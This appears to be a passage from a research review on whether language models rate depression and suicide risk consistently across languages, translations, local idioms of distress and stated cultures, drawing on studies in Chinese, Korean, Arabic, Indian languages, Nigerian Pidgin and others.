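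Differences in what happens after a flag are a better reason to vary thresholds. Asking someone directly whether they are thinking of suicide carries little risk, so it makes sense to use the same low threshold for every group. Contacting the police is much more drastic, and where attempting suicide is a crime, it could harm even someone the model had flagged correctly. A service there should require stronger evidence before involving the police, or rule that out, without making it harder to get a supportive reply or a call from a counsellor.

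More information about people near the cut-off would reduce the conflict between equal measurement and equal error rates. Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving extra questions to everyone who scores in that range, whatever their group, because most errors occur there. A chatbot could do the same by asking people follow-up questions before it rates them, as long as the questions work equally well in each language.

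## Does a model judge the same message alike in different languages?

A threshold shift is hard to detect because evaluators rarely know how distressed the people in each group are. They can avoid this problem by giving a model the same message in two languages. The writer's distress is the same in both versions, so any systematic difference in the ratings must come from the language or the translation.

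In this paired design, researchers translate each message, and usually the model's instructions too, then compare the model's ratings of the two versions. They can count the messages rated too low in only one language, which reveals more than a difference in averages. The design can't show whether Chinese and American users would have written the same message. It also can't show whether translating the message or translating the instructions changed the rating, unless researchers also test Chinese messages with English instructions.

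### Depression severity in English and Chinese

*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, by Jiayi Xu and Xiyang Hu, applies the design to depression. Xu and Hu used software to translate severity-labeled English social media posts into Chinese, then asked GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B to rate each version as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. They ran every prompt 30 times and kept the most common answer.

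Accuracy was low and similar in both languages (44.6% in English and 43.3% in Chinese for GPT-4o), but GPT-4o and Qwen3 both underrated more posts in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o underrated 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. Overall, it underrated 21.7% of posts in Chinese and 18.5% in English. Qwen3 underrated 46 posts only in Chinese and 17 only in English.

Both models still rated posts too high on average. With the levels numbered from 0 to 3, GPT-4o's ratings were 0.29 levels too high in English and 0.21 in Chinese. A company that checked only the average error would conclude that the model worked slightly better in Chinese.

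The gap was widest for moderate and severe posts, which in the factor model suggests that Chinese has a lower loading as well as a lower intercept. If Chinese lowered every rating by the same amount, only the intercept would differ. Suppose Chinese ratings were 0.05 levels lower for minimal posts and 0.2 levels lower for severe ones. The intercept would be lower by 0.05, and the loading by 0.05 per level of severity. Adding 0.05 to every Chinese rating would correct the minimal posts but leave the severe ones 0.15 levels too low.

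More erratic ratings in Chinese could explain only part of this. Random errors would raise the ratings of minimal posts, but the Chinese ratings of those posts were lower too.

Xu and Hu repeated the test without the opening sentence that assigned the model a role and found the same pattern. When they used a different translation service, GPT-4o underrated 24 posts only in Chinese and 15 only in English, a much smaller gap than before, while Qwen3's gap stayed large (33 and 10). The choice of translation service may therefore explain some of GPT-4o's original gap.

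### Stigma as a possible cause

Xu and Hu suspected that Chinese text contains more stigma about mental illness and that models learn it. To test this, they gave both models six stigma questionnaires, which produced seven scores. GPT-4o scored higher in Chinese on all seven and Qwen3 on six. The largest difference was in GPT-4o's score for the shame of seeking psychological help, which rose from 2.33 in English to 2.86 in Chinese on a five-point scale. GPT-4o's smallest difference (4.39 in English and 4.44 in Chinese on a seven-point scale) disappeared when the researchers used a setting that makes answers more random.

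These averages are weak evidence that the models are more prejudiced in Chinese. The researchers compared them without an invariance test, so some items may work differently in translation, and asking each item 100 times does not solve that. One questionnaire is also about what "most people" think of former mental patients, so a higher score in Chinese could be an accurate description of public opinion in China.

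The models also had to spot stigma in conversations about Avery, a fictional person with depression. In one, a participant said they would be on guard around Avery in case of a violent outburst. Qwen3 caught 54.7% of the stigmatizing conversations in English and 44.1% in Chinese. GPT-4o caught 46.6% in English and 42.8% in Chinese.

Xu and Hu interpret this as a stricter threshold in Chinese. A stricter threshold alone would usually raise the share of flags that are correct, but that share did not rise. Without the role sentence, GPT-4o's share of correct flags fell from 93% in English to 83% in Chinese, so the model may also have been worse at telling the two kinds of conversation apart in Chinese.

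It is also unclear whether the questionnaire scores are related to the missed cases. GPT-4o's scores rose more than Qwen3's on five of the seven measures, but Qwen3's detection of stigma fell more. These results do not support a relationship, although two models would be too few to establish one.

### A stated country and advice to see a therapist

In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) varied the prompt's language and the persona's country separately. They gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a two-sentence message from a friend who could not concentrate and had no energy. They wrote the prompt in English or Chinese and told the model to answer like a bilingual person who had grown up in the United States or China. The model rated how depressed the friend was and how likely it would be to recommend a therapist, both from 0 to 100.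 They ran each combination 100 times.

| Model and rating | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, depression | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o, advice to see a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, depression | 62.9 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, advice to see a therapist | 70.0 | 46.1 |

ChatGPT-4o rated the friend as more depressed when the prompt named China (68.6) than when it named the United States (66.3). If writing the prompt in Chinese lowered the rating by acting as a cue for Chinese culture, naming China should have lowered it too. The country named did not significantly change ChatGPT-4o's advice.

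For DeepSeek-V3's advice, language and country worked in the same direction. The reported averages imply these scores for each combination:

| Country in the prompt | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.9 | 56.2 |
| China | 67.1 | 36.0 |

The prompt makes these results hard to interpret. Because the model was imitating a person from a specific country, a low score could reflect its prediction that someone in China would be less likely to suggest therapy to a friend, rather than its own judgment of what the friend needs. The study also had no reference label to check the ratings against. Jia and colleagues describe the message as a sign of mild depression, so the higher English ratings may be less accurate.

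### How bilingual people respond

The experiment followed earlier research with people. Heller, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally Anchored Mental-Health Attitudes*, asked native Chinese speakers who also knew English to read about a depressed person in one of the two languages and say whether the person should see a therapist. Among 201 participants living in the United States, the average answer was 85.9 out of 100 in English and 75.3 in Chinese. Ratings of the person's depression were almost identical, at 3.36 out of 5 in English and 3.32 in Chinese.

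The effect on advice did not appear in the second experiment, with 195 people in Beijing (87.0 and 86.9). They had first read about someone with symptoms of diabetes and strongly recommended seeing a doctor in both languages, which may have influenced their next answer. In two further Beijing experiments without the diabetes case, advice was about 4 points stronger in English.

The last experiment offered a clue to the cause. Participants who held more traditional Asian values recommended therapy less strongly in Chinese, but their values made no difference in English, though the evidence for this contrast was borderline (p = 0.06). English may have reminded people of Western attitudes to therapy, or using a foreign language may have weakened the influence of norms they learned in Chinese. Only the first explanation could easily apply to a model, because a model has no childhood language.

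Jia and colleagues present their results as consistent with these findings. Their advice results are consistent, but the first human experiment found no difference in perceived depression, and the small difference in the last one was not significant. DeepSeek-V3 was therefore not reproducing a known human tendency when it rated the same friend 23 points less depressed in Chinese. The human results also fit poorly with GPT-4o's higher stigma scores, because people in two of the experiments by Heller and colleagues expressed slightly more favourable attitudes to seeking psychological help in Chinese than in English.

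People's reports of their own symptoms can also depend on language. In *Language-Dependent Expression of Anxiety and Depression Symptoms in Japanese-English Bilinguals*, the same people reported more anxiety in Japanese than in English, but not more depression overall. Evaluators who use questionnaire answers as reference labels should therefore record which language each person answered in.

### Which differences matter in practice

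ChatGPT-4o's difference of 1.5 points in rated depression is statistically significant but too small to matter for most decisions. DeepSeek-V3's difference could change a decision, since a service using a cut-off of 50 would flag the friend almost every time in English and never in Chinese. However, DeepSeek-V3 gave 40 in all 200 Chinese runs, so the result amounts to a single repeated answer to one message.

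The gaps in advice, 9 points for ChatGPT-4o and 24 for DeepSeek-V3, would matter if they carried over to real conversations, because a model could then refer fewer people in one language even if it judged distress equally in both. Nobody has shown that they do, since a rated likelihood of recommending therapy is not the same as a recommendation.

GPT-4o's extra underratings in Chinese are few compared with the changes Lin produced in small models just by reordering the answer letters. But random prompt effects may cancel out across many users, whereas the shift in Chinese was consistently downward and largest for the people who most needed help.

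### Korean notes and Lebanese helpline calls

Xu and Hu's posts all began in English, so the Chinese versions had the disadvantage of being translations. Two studies reverse this arrangement.

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, used 200 Korean notes that psychiatrists in training had written about emergency patients. A small model with 7 billion parameters translated the notes into English, then used each version to choose among four diagnoses. Its first choice was right for 59% of the Korean originals and 74.5% of the English translations. It also listed five clues for each diagnosis, and 30.2% of the clues from the Korean notes were made up, compared with 13.4% of those from the translations.

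Much of the gap in diagnoses came from the model's bias towards bipolar disorder when it read the Korean notes. The researchers had selected 50 patients with each diagnosis, but the model put bipolar disorder first for 119 of the 200 Korean notes, compared with 45 of the English ones. When it could name two diagnoses, its accuracy was about 90% in both languages. The translations contained about two errors per 250 words, but the reviewers judged none serious enough to change a diagnosis. The model also did better in English whether a translation had few errors or many. However, translation may have made some Korean expressions more explicit.

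*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to Lebanon's national suicide-prevention line. The researchers classed a call as high-risk if the operator had recorded that the caller had thought of a method of suicide, intended to act or had a plan. They trained five models separately on Arabic transcripts and English translations of the same calls, then tested them on 60 other calls, 18 of them high-risk. AceGPT is a family of models that specialise in Arabic.

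| Model | Caught in Arabic | Caught in English | AUC in Arabic | AUC in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| AceGPT 8B | 6 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| AceGPT 70B | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Four of the five models caught more high-risk calls in English than in Arabic. The larger AceGPT model had no gap, which fits the idea that weak Arabic causes it, but the smaller AceGPT model had the largest gap. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked the calls slightly better in Arabic but caught fewer of the high-risk ones because its threshold was stricter in that language. Lowering the threshold for Arabic could fix that, but it would not fix Llama's poorer ranking in Arabic.

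With only 18 high-risk calls, these comparisons are rough. The 95% interval for 16 of 18 runs from 67% to 97%, and for 12 of 18 from 44% to 84%. The labels are the operators' assessments, and Ma and colleagues did not know whether any caller later attempted suicide. Still, the study used real callers, and it shows that translation into English does not always hide risk.

### The effect of translation alone

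Researchers can isolate the effect of translation by translating a text into English and back, then comparing the result with the original in the same language. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026), using eight datasets on depression and suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

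Back-translation lowered the scores of all seven models in nearly every test. When GPT-4o was prompted to reason step by step, its score fell from 0.94 to 0.87 in Portuguese and from 0.84 to 0.77 in Spanish. Smaller models usually lost more. For example, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 dropped from 0.80 to 0.60 in Portuguese. Translation can therefore reduce accuracy even when the language and its cultural associations stay the same.

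However, the figures are suspiciously regular. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o lost exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost exactly 0.06, even though the translations varied greatly in quality. On a measure of preserved meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, the Portuguese texts scored 0.86 and the Spanish ones 0.36. Raihan and colleagues conclude that losses depended on the language and the translation quality, but these results show no such pattern. Other researchers should reproduce the results before anyone relies on the size of the losses.

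Mathematics offers a clearer example of how a faulty test can create a language gap. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 solved 97.6% of a set of school problems in English but only 80% in French. Some translations had changed the problems. One German version, for example, dropped the word "not" from a question about how many girls were not scouts. The scoring program also misread French numbers, in which a dot can separate thousands. After the researchers corrected the test problems and the scoring, GPT-5 reached 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French.

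Researchers have found faulty translations by looking for questions that most strong models got wrong. That method needs an answer key, which distress ratings don't have, so a lost "not" in a message about suicide could go unnoticed. Evaluators could instead ask the same factual questions about the original and the translation, such as how long the person has slept badly, and check the translation wherever the answers differ.

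### Weak language ability, translation or a learned norm?

Each explanation for a language gap predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What one would expect | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ability in the language | Factual mistakes about the message, and a smaller gap in stronger models | Ask which symptoms the person mentions and how long they have lasted |
| Translation | A gap that changes with the translator or with the original language | Start with texts in each language and translate in both directions |
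| Learned cultural norm | The model gets the facts right in both languages but rates or advises differently | Compare depression with an illness that carries less stigma, such as diabetes |

The Korean results fit weak language ability best. The model invented more clues in Korean than in English. It also answered fewer psychiatry exam questions correctly (32% against 46%), and norms about distress should have little effect on exam answers. The Lebanese results may have the same cause, but the English translations could also have made vague or fragmented speech easier to interpret.

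Xu and Hu's severity gap is harder to explain. They chose Chinese partly because models have plenty of Chinese text to learn from, and accuracy barely changed while severity ratings fell. This fits a learned norm better than weak ability in Chinese. But translation could also have softened the posts, and two translation services might soften them in the same way. Testing posts originally written in Chinese alongside their English translations would help distinguish these explanations. The translations should receive lower ratings if translation weakens expressions of distress, whereas the originals should if a Chinese norm is responsible.

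DeepSeek-V3's constant rating of 40 looks more like a default answer than a norm. Its rating in Chinese stayed the same whichever country the prompt named, while its advice changed by about 20 points. Neither English–Chinese study included a physical illness, so the gaps in advice could also reflect a general difference in how the models use a 100-point scale in Chinese.

There is little evidence on newer models. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (Xu and Abdullah, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and four other models on interviews with 12 simulated patients whose depression varied in severity. The models had to pick the more depressed patient in each pair. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right for 94% of the pairs in English, 91% in Bengali, 85% in Mandarin and 83% in Hindi. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right for 84% in English but only 45% in Bengali, slightly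 worse than guessing.

Another model generated the interviews separately in each language, so this was not a strict paired test. The patients may have described their symptoms less clearly outside English, or the judges may have understood them less well. Xu and Abdullah acknowledge that they cannot separate these two explanations. Like any check of rankings within one group, the test also cannot reveal a threshold shift.

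No published study appears to have repeated Xu and Hu's severity test on the leading models of late 2026. The mathematics results suggest that gaps due to weak language ability shrink as models improve, at least in widely spoken languages. They give no reason to expect gaps due to cultural norms to shrink too, since a more fluent model might reproduce those norms more faithfully.

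## Do models recognise distress expressed in local idioms?

To test whether a model recognises distress as a community expresses it, evaluators need texts that people from the community wrote or spoke themselves, because paired translations cannot show this.

### What translated messages leave out

Many test sets in other languages are translations of English posts. For example, Skianis, Pavlopoulos and Doğruöz (2024), in *Severity Prediction in Mental Health*, built a multilingual dataset by translating widely used mental health datasets. The translations keep the original writers' way of describing distress. If an American writes that she feels worthless and can't get out of bed, the Bambara version will still describe those feelings in her terms and won't use a local idiom such as a crying heart.

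Suppose that 100 depressed people write to a chatbot, and 40 describe sadness directly while 60 use local idioms. A model that recognises every direct statement but no idioms would get a perfect score on a translated test and still miss the other 60 people.

Translation can also change how serious a message sounds. *Communication Errors in Human–Chatbot Interactions* examined ChatGPT-3.5's Arabic replies to questions about mental health. The model translated "mental" disorders with an Arabic word that strictly means psychosis. A test item with the same mistake would describe a more serious illness than the English original.

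### Three reading errors

As van der Boor and van der Boor warn, models trained mostly on Western clinical categories may refer people to the wrong service or to none. They may also mistake normal reactions to a crisis for a disorder. Three separate errors can lead to these outcomes.

| Error | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed idiom | A model takes a Tamil speaker's "my heart hurts so much" for a cardiac complaint | Nobody asks about depression |
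| Idiom forced into a diagnosis | A model records "thinking too much" as major depression and asks nothing further | The wrong treatment, and the person's own explanation is lost |
| Ordinary speech read as illness | A model takes religious talk about an evil world for hopelessness | A needless alarm or referral |

Evaluators need different texts to detect each error. A test can reveal missed idioms only if it includes texts by distressed people who use them, and false alarms about ordinary speech only if it includes texts by people who are well. To detect forced diagnoses, it must include the same idiom from people with different conditions and from people with none. If every text came from a depressed patient, a model could score perfectly by treating every idiom as depression.

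### Mood phrases in 11 languages

In *Lost without translation*, Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) collected native phrases through an online survey in India. They asked how people in each of four mood states would answer the question "how has your mood been for the past two weeks?" in their own language. The states were depression, normal mood, euphoric mania and dysphoric mania, in which a person is agitated and irritable rather than elated.

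The survey drew 736 responses. After removing duplicates and irrelevant answers, the researchers had 247 phrases: 75 for depression, 60 for euphoric mania, 58 for a normal mood and 54 for dysphoric mania. More than half were in Bengali (73) or Hindi (66). The other languages were Kannada, Assamese, Tamil, Malayalam, English, Khasi, Telugu, Manipuri and Punjabi, some with only four phrases.

The researchers then tested embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings should have similar numbers. The k-means algorithm sorted the 247 embeddings into four clusters without using the moods. If the embeddings captured mood, each cluster would contain one mood.

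The composite score combines four measures of how well the clusters matched the moods:

score = 0.5 × ARI + 0.4 × NMI + 0.05 × homogeneity + 0.05 × completeness

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures agreement between clusters and moods, corrected for chance. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much a phrase's cluster reveals about its mood. Homogeneity is high when each cluster contains phrases for only one mood, and completeness is high when all the phrases for a mood share a cluster. A composite score of 1 is perfect, and random clusters score about 0.

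| Text | Embedding model | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Original phrases in native scripts | IndicBERT | 0.002 |
| Original phrases in Roman letters | Gemini | 0.003 |
| English translation by Sarvam-M | Gemini | 0.107 |
| English translation by Sarvam Translate | Gemini | 0.114 |
| English translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini | 0.601 |
| English translation by bilingual psychiatrists | Gemini | 0.616 |
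| The psychiatrists' English, translated into Chinese | Qwen3 | 0.671 |

Without translation, the clusters barely corresponded to mood. When the researchers labelled each IndicBERT cluster with its most common mood, 31% of the phrases had the right label. Labelling every phrase "depression" would have been right for 30%. With the psychiatrists' translations and Gemini's embeddings, 81% of the phrases had the right label.

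The models built specifically for Indian languages did badly. IndicBERT did no better than Gemini's general embedding model on the original phrases, and translations by Sarvam's two systems scored less than a fifth as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Shivaprakash and colleagues suggest that such models learn from formal texts such as Wikipedia and news articles, which contain little everyday emotional language.

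### What a test of embeddings can show

Shivaprakash and colleagues conclude that current models cannot meaningfully represent mood states directly from Indian languages. Their results do not justify this broad claim, partly because they clustered all 11 languages together. Suppose Hindi and Kannada phrases lie 10 centimetres apart on a map, and within each language sad phrases lie 2 centimetres from happy ones. An algorithm told to find two clusters will separate Hindi from Kannada and score about zero for mood, even though sad and happy phrases are clearly separated within each language.

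The supplement lists 23 example phrases with the labels they received in native script. All six phrases in Kannada, Tamil and Malayalam were labelled as normal mood, including the Tamil "my heart hurts so much". All 17 phrases in the other languages were labelled as depression, including a Hindi speaker's "I'm very happy". The phrases seem to have been grouped by language or script more than by mood. Translating everything into English removes differences in language and script, which would raise the score even if the original embeddings had captured mood well.

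The native-script versions also contained errors, because most respondents typed in Roman letters and software converted the text. The software repeatedly turned the Hindi *mann*, meaning mind or heart, into a word for honour. These errors cannot fully explain the low scores, since the Roman versions scored about as badly.

Translating an idiom can also mean interpreting it. The psychiatrists translated a Kannada phrase that literally means "my head gets very hot" as "I get very worked up", so the embedding model didn't have to interpret the idiom itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations did almost as well as the psychiatrists', which suggests that this model, at least, interpreted most of the phrases correctly.

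The mood labels also limit the result. Respondents gave nearly the same Kannada phrase for depression and for dysphoric mania, and the psychiatrists translated both as "My mind has been very restless". No reader could tell which mood was meant without more context. Most responses came from people who said they were mental health professionals, so the phrases are largely clinicians' versions of what patients say. Many, such as "my mood is bad", are plain statements rather than idioms.

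The near-zero score matters most for software that uses embeddings directly, for example to sort incoming messages. It is much weaker evidence about a chatbot, which can use the rest of a conversation and ask what a phrase means. The study did not test whether a conversational model can name the mood behind a phrase or rate its severity. The phrases are published, so others could run that test one language at a time.

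### Depression screening in Nigerian Pidgin

A pilot study in Nigeria, *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing a model's judgment. It collected 432 spoken responses from adults aged 18 to 40, using prompts that matched the nine PHQ-9 items. One prompt asked the speaker to describe a time of restful sleep.

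A team of psychologists, computational linguists and native speakers scored the severity of each transcribed response from 0 to 3, marked it as literal or idiomatic, and wrote down what any slang meant. The researchers trained three models on 345 of the responses and tested them on 42. GPT-4.1 scored severity correctly 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Gemma 3 4B and 71.8% for the smaller Phi-3-mini.

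These results show that a model can learn to reproduce a local team's labels from a few hundred examples, but 42 responses give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If GPT-4.1 got 40 of them right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 99%. None of the three reported accuracies corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 42. They may be averages over several runs, but the paper does not explain them.

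It is also unclear how much the training helped, because the researchers did not report how the models did before it, and GPT-4.1 may already have understood Pidgin well. They also did not compare the labels with a diagnostic interview or with the speakers' own PHQ-9 scores. Each prompt asked about a particular symptom, which gave the models a strong clue to what an idiom referred to and made it easier to interpret than one in a message that doesn't answer a question.

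A model trained on the labels could also learn to force idioms into fixed categories. Olufadewa and colleagues write that "my head dey heavy" may convey tiredness, low mood or a loss of pleasure, but in their example annotation, almost the same phrase means low energy or mental fatigue. A model that learned this meaning would match the team's labels but misread a speaker who meant low mood.

### A proposed map of Indian expressions

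*Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (Kandala, Kandala and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an ontology, a structured map of concepts and the links between them, to avoid giving each idiom a single meaning. The map would include patients' expressions and clinical categories from the DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Links would connect expressions to related ones in the same language, to equivalents in other languages, and to clinical categories.

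A language model would suggest links, each with a reason and a confidence score. Native speakers would then check usage, clinicians medical relevance, and anthropologists cultural meaning. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, they would keep both interpretations on the map. An expression with no clinical equivalent could remain on the map without a diagnosis.

One example is a Hindi sentence that the paper translates as "I am anxious" (*mujhe ghabraahat mehsoos ho rahi hai*). The entry would explain that people often say it about passing stress or sadness, that the feeling may correspond to anxiety symptoms if it persists, and that the phrase alone is not diagnostic. A chatbot with access to this entry would have a reason to ask how long the feeling had lasted.

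The proposal includes no results, so nobody knows whether such a map would improve a model's judgments. The method would use embeddings to suggest equivalent expressions across languages for experts to check, but the Indian mood study gives reason to doubt the quality of those suggestions. A map can record the range of severity an idiom covers, but the chatbot would still have to judge how severe a particular person's distress is within that range.

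### Earlier findings on country and race

Before these studies, researchers had mostly tested older and smaller models on social media posts in English. In *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, Abdelkadir, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered Twitter posts by 267 users who had disclosed depression and 264 comparison users in seven countries. They trained models on two standard Twitter datasets and tested them on these users' posts.

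The strongest set-up, a specialised mental health model called MentalLongformer trained on the larger dataset, identified 90% of the depressed users in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, but 48% of those in India, Nigeria, the Philippines and South Africa. The rate was lowest in the Philippines (31%) and Nigeria (33%), although the Nigerian sample included only 15 depressed users.

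Much of this gap seems to arise because the model had a lower threshold for flagging depression in the three richer countries. The reported scores imply that about 55% of its flags were correct there, compared with about 67% in the other four countries. If each region had as many comparison users as depressed ones, the model wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the comparison users in the richer countries and about a quarter in the others. It was therefore much more likely to label users in the richer countries as depressed, whether or not they were, and was not clearly better at telling the two groups apart there.

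The researchers examined the posts that another of their models had misread to find out why. The word "god" was prominent in those from Nigeria and India, and "work" in those from the richer countries. Some users also switched languages, including one who wrote in English about feeling dead inside and then in Tagalog about wanting a very long holiday.

This test probably left out many people who use local idioms. Abdelkadir and colleagues found their depressed users by searching for English phrases such as "I'm depressed", so a Nigerian who wrote only about a heavy head would not have been in the sample. They acknowledge that people in other countries may disclose depression differently.

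Expressions of distress also differ within one country and language. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, compared the Facebook posts and PHQ-9 scores of 868 Americans, half of them Black and half White, matched by age and gender. White participants used "I" and "me" more often the more depressed they were, but Black participants did not. Five groups of negative words, including words about worthlessness and not belonging, followed the same pattern.

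Training the model on Black participants' posts did not improve its predictions of their depression. The predictions correlated with their depression scores at 0.13, the same as those from the model trained on White participants, and so accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the scores. This suggests that learning from White people's posts was not the only reason models failed on Black participants.

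Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in markers they did not measure, such as tone of voice. Two replies argued that the evidence was too weak to support the first explanation. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, pointed out that Facebook is public and that people may save depressive feelings for private conversations. He also expected newer models, trained on far more text, to do better.

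In the other reply, *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) pointed out that the model trained on Black participants' posts did better on White participants (0.20) than on Black ones, although models normally do best on the kind of people they were trained on. Wang noted that neither of the proposed explanations accounts for this, and that the study had used a weak method to adapt its language model.

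The PHQ-9 scores may be part of the explanation. In Gupta's *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, the psychologist Ryan Boyd said that standard questionnaires may work less well for some groups, such as Black men. If the scores were less accurate for Black participants, every model would appear to do worse on them, regardless of whose posts it was trained on. The effect would be similar if Black participants were more guarded in their posts.

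A later comparison gives only weak support to De Freitas's optimism about newer models. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) used transcripts of American interviews. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of depressed people and the share of non-depressed people that a model classified correctly. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

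| Group | Mental-RoBERTa (older network) | GPT-4o-mini (with one example) |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Hispanic | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| White | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Mental-RoBERTa missed every depressed Hispanic participant, but there were only three. GPT-4o-mini did best on African American participants, the opposite of what the Facebook study suggests. Interviews are longer and more private than Facebook posts, which may have helped. But only nine of the African American participants were depressed, so the order of the groups could easily change in another sample.

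### Ordinary speech read as illness

Junias and colleagues also examined some of the older network's false alarms. It labelled one man as depressed, possibly because he had spoken of how evil the world is and of feeling nervous. The researchers suspected that casual phrases such as "normal kid stuff" and "I don't even know" had led it to misclassify a Hispanic participant. These explanations are guesses, but they show how a model could mistake a healthy person's religious or informal speech for a sign of depression.

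The best evidence that language models make this error comes from Aquilina and colleagues' study of Reddit forums. The open-weight models overrated 40% to 42% of posts in the forums for veterans, women and non-binary people, but 27% in the men's forum. The researchers read two models' explanations for their ratings and traced most of the overrating to two patterns. The models matched an emotional phrase to a severity level regardless of its context, or inferred that someone was struggling to function when the post did not say so. The researchers treat these patterns as tentative because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its rating.

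Not every model tends to overestimate distress. When community readers saw no distress or only mild distress, Claude Opus 4 rated 16% of posts too high and 21% too low. Lowering every model's ratings to prevent false alarms would make Claude Opus 4 miss more people in distress.

### Tests of newer models

Tests from 2026 cover skills related to recognising distress idioms. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that leading models interpret idioms well in languages with plenty of training text but struggle in others. Most of these idioms are unrelated to distress.

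A model may also understand an idiom but misjudge how serious the distress is. *Beyond Understanding* (2026) tested models on Egyptian Arabic idioms and found accuracy about 14% lower when they had to use an idiom appropriately than when they had to understand it. Seeing the idiom in a sentence raised accuracy by about 11%. On idioms whose connotations the human annotators all agreed on, the best model matched them only 86% of the time. Such errors matter for distress because an idiom's connotations can show whether someone is describing an everyday worry or a crisis.

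*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adapt health advice to norms that a person has only hinted at. It simulated 60 people from six cultures, gave each a history of conversations with an assistant, and had each ask 52 real health questions. With the history, GPT-5.2 adapted to 6.5% of the norms a person followed and 51.7% of those the person avoided. Without it, the figures were 3.5% and 47.3%, so the model could do fairly well on avoided norms by ignoring culture. The grader, also GPT-5.2, agreed with human annotators only about 63% of the time.

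None of these tests requires a model to rate distress. A direct test could use a single idiom, such as *hamin*, the word for worry in Mali, at several levels of severity. One woman might write that she has *hamin* because she is short of money for tonight's meal, and another that *hamin* has kept her indoors for weeks. A model that rated both messages as severe would be treating the word as a diagnosis, and one that rated both as mild would be missing how serious the second woman's distress is.

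## Does telling a model about a person's culture improve its judgment?

If a model underrates distress in one group's messages, an obvious remedy is to tell it the writer's culture. A model told that the writer speaks Tamil might interpret "my heart hurts so much" as a possible sign of depression instead of a heart problem. But it might also rate the writer as it would a typical Tamil speaker, regardless of what the writer said.

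### How culture enters a judgment

Bayes' theorem separates these two effects. For a person from group g who has written a particular text:

odds of depression = [P(text | depressed, g) / P(text | not depressed, g)] × (odds of depression in g)

The ratio in brackets compares how often depressed and non-depressed members of the group write such text, so it reflects what the text means there. The last term is the group's base rate of depression.

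Suppose 10% of a group is depressed, and depressed members are ten times as likely as others to write that their heart hurts. Then the phrase raises the odds that a writer is depressed from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of 53%. A model that doesn't recognize the idiom and gives it no weight will still estimate 10%. Telling the model the writer's culture helps if it then gives the phrase the right weight.

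Suppose the model knows the idiom but assumes that only 5% of the group is depressed. The probability that someone using the same words is depressed then falls to 34%. If the 5% is accurate, this is a sound forecast, but a depressed person's rating depends on how common depression is among the rest of the group, as in Kelley's formula. If the 5% comes from a stereotype, the rating is wrong.

Evaluators can look for each effect by adding the same statement about the person's culture to several messages. Knowing an idiom should mainly change the ratings of messages that contain it. Assuming a different base rate of distress would also change the rating of a plain statement such as "I have felt sad every day for a month". The test is imperfect because even a plain statement can mean more in a community where people rarely make it.

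### Nationality and the choice of symptoms

*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models link nationality to symptoms as clinical studies have. Each prompt described a person with depression who was American, Canadian, Australian, Japanese, Chinese or Indian. The model had to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14 based on the DSM-5, five of them bodily and nine psychological. One version of the prompt gave only the nationality, and another also told the model to consider the person's cultural background. GPT-4o and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered each prompt 100 times.

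The researchers subtracted the share of bodily symptoms chosen for the three Western nationalities from the share chosen for the three Asian ones. They expected a positive difference, in line with the clinical literature. They tested 30 settings in English, combining five models, three numbers of symptoms and two prompts, and only three matched the expected pattern. In all three, the model could choose just one symptom. When it could choose three or five, the difference was typically only 3 to 5 percentage points in either direction.

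The models mostly ranked the symptoms in the same order for everyone. The table shows averages over the five models, and 100% would mean a symptom appeared in every answer. The local-language prompts covered only the Asian nationalities.

| Symptom | English prompts | Japanese, Chinese or Hindi prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue (bodily) | 62% | 64% |
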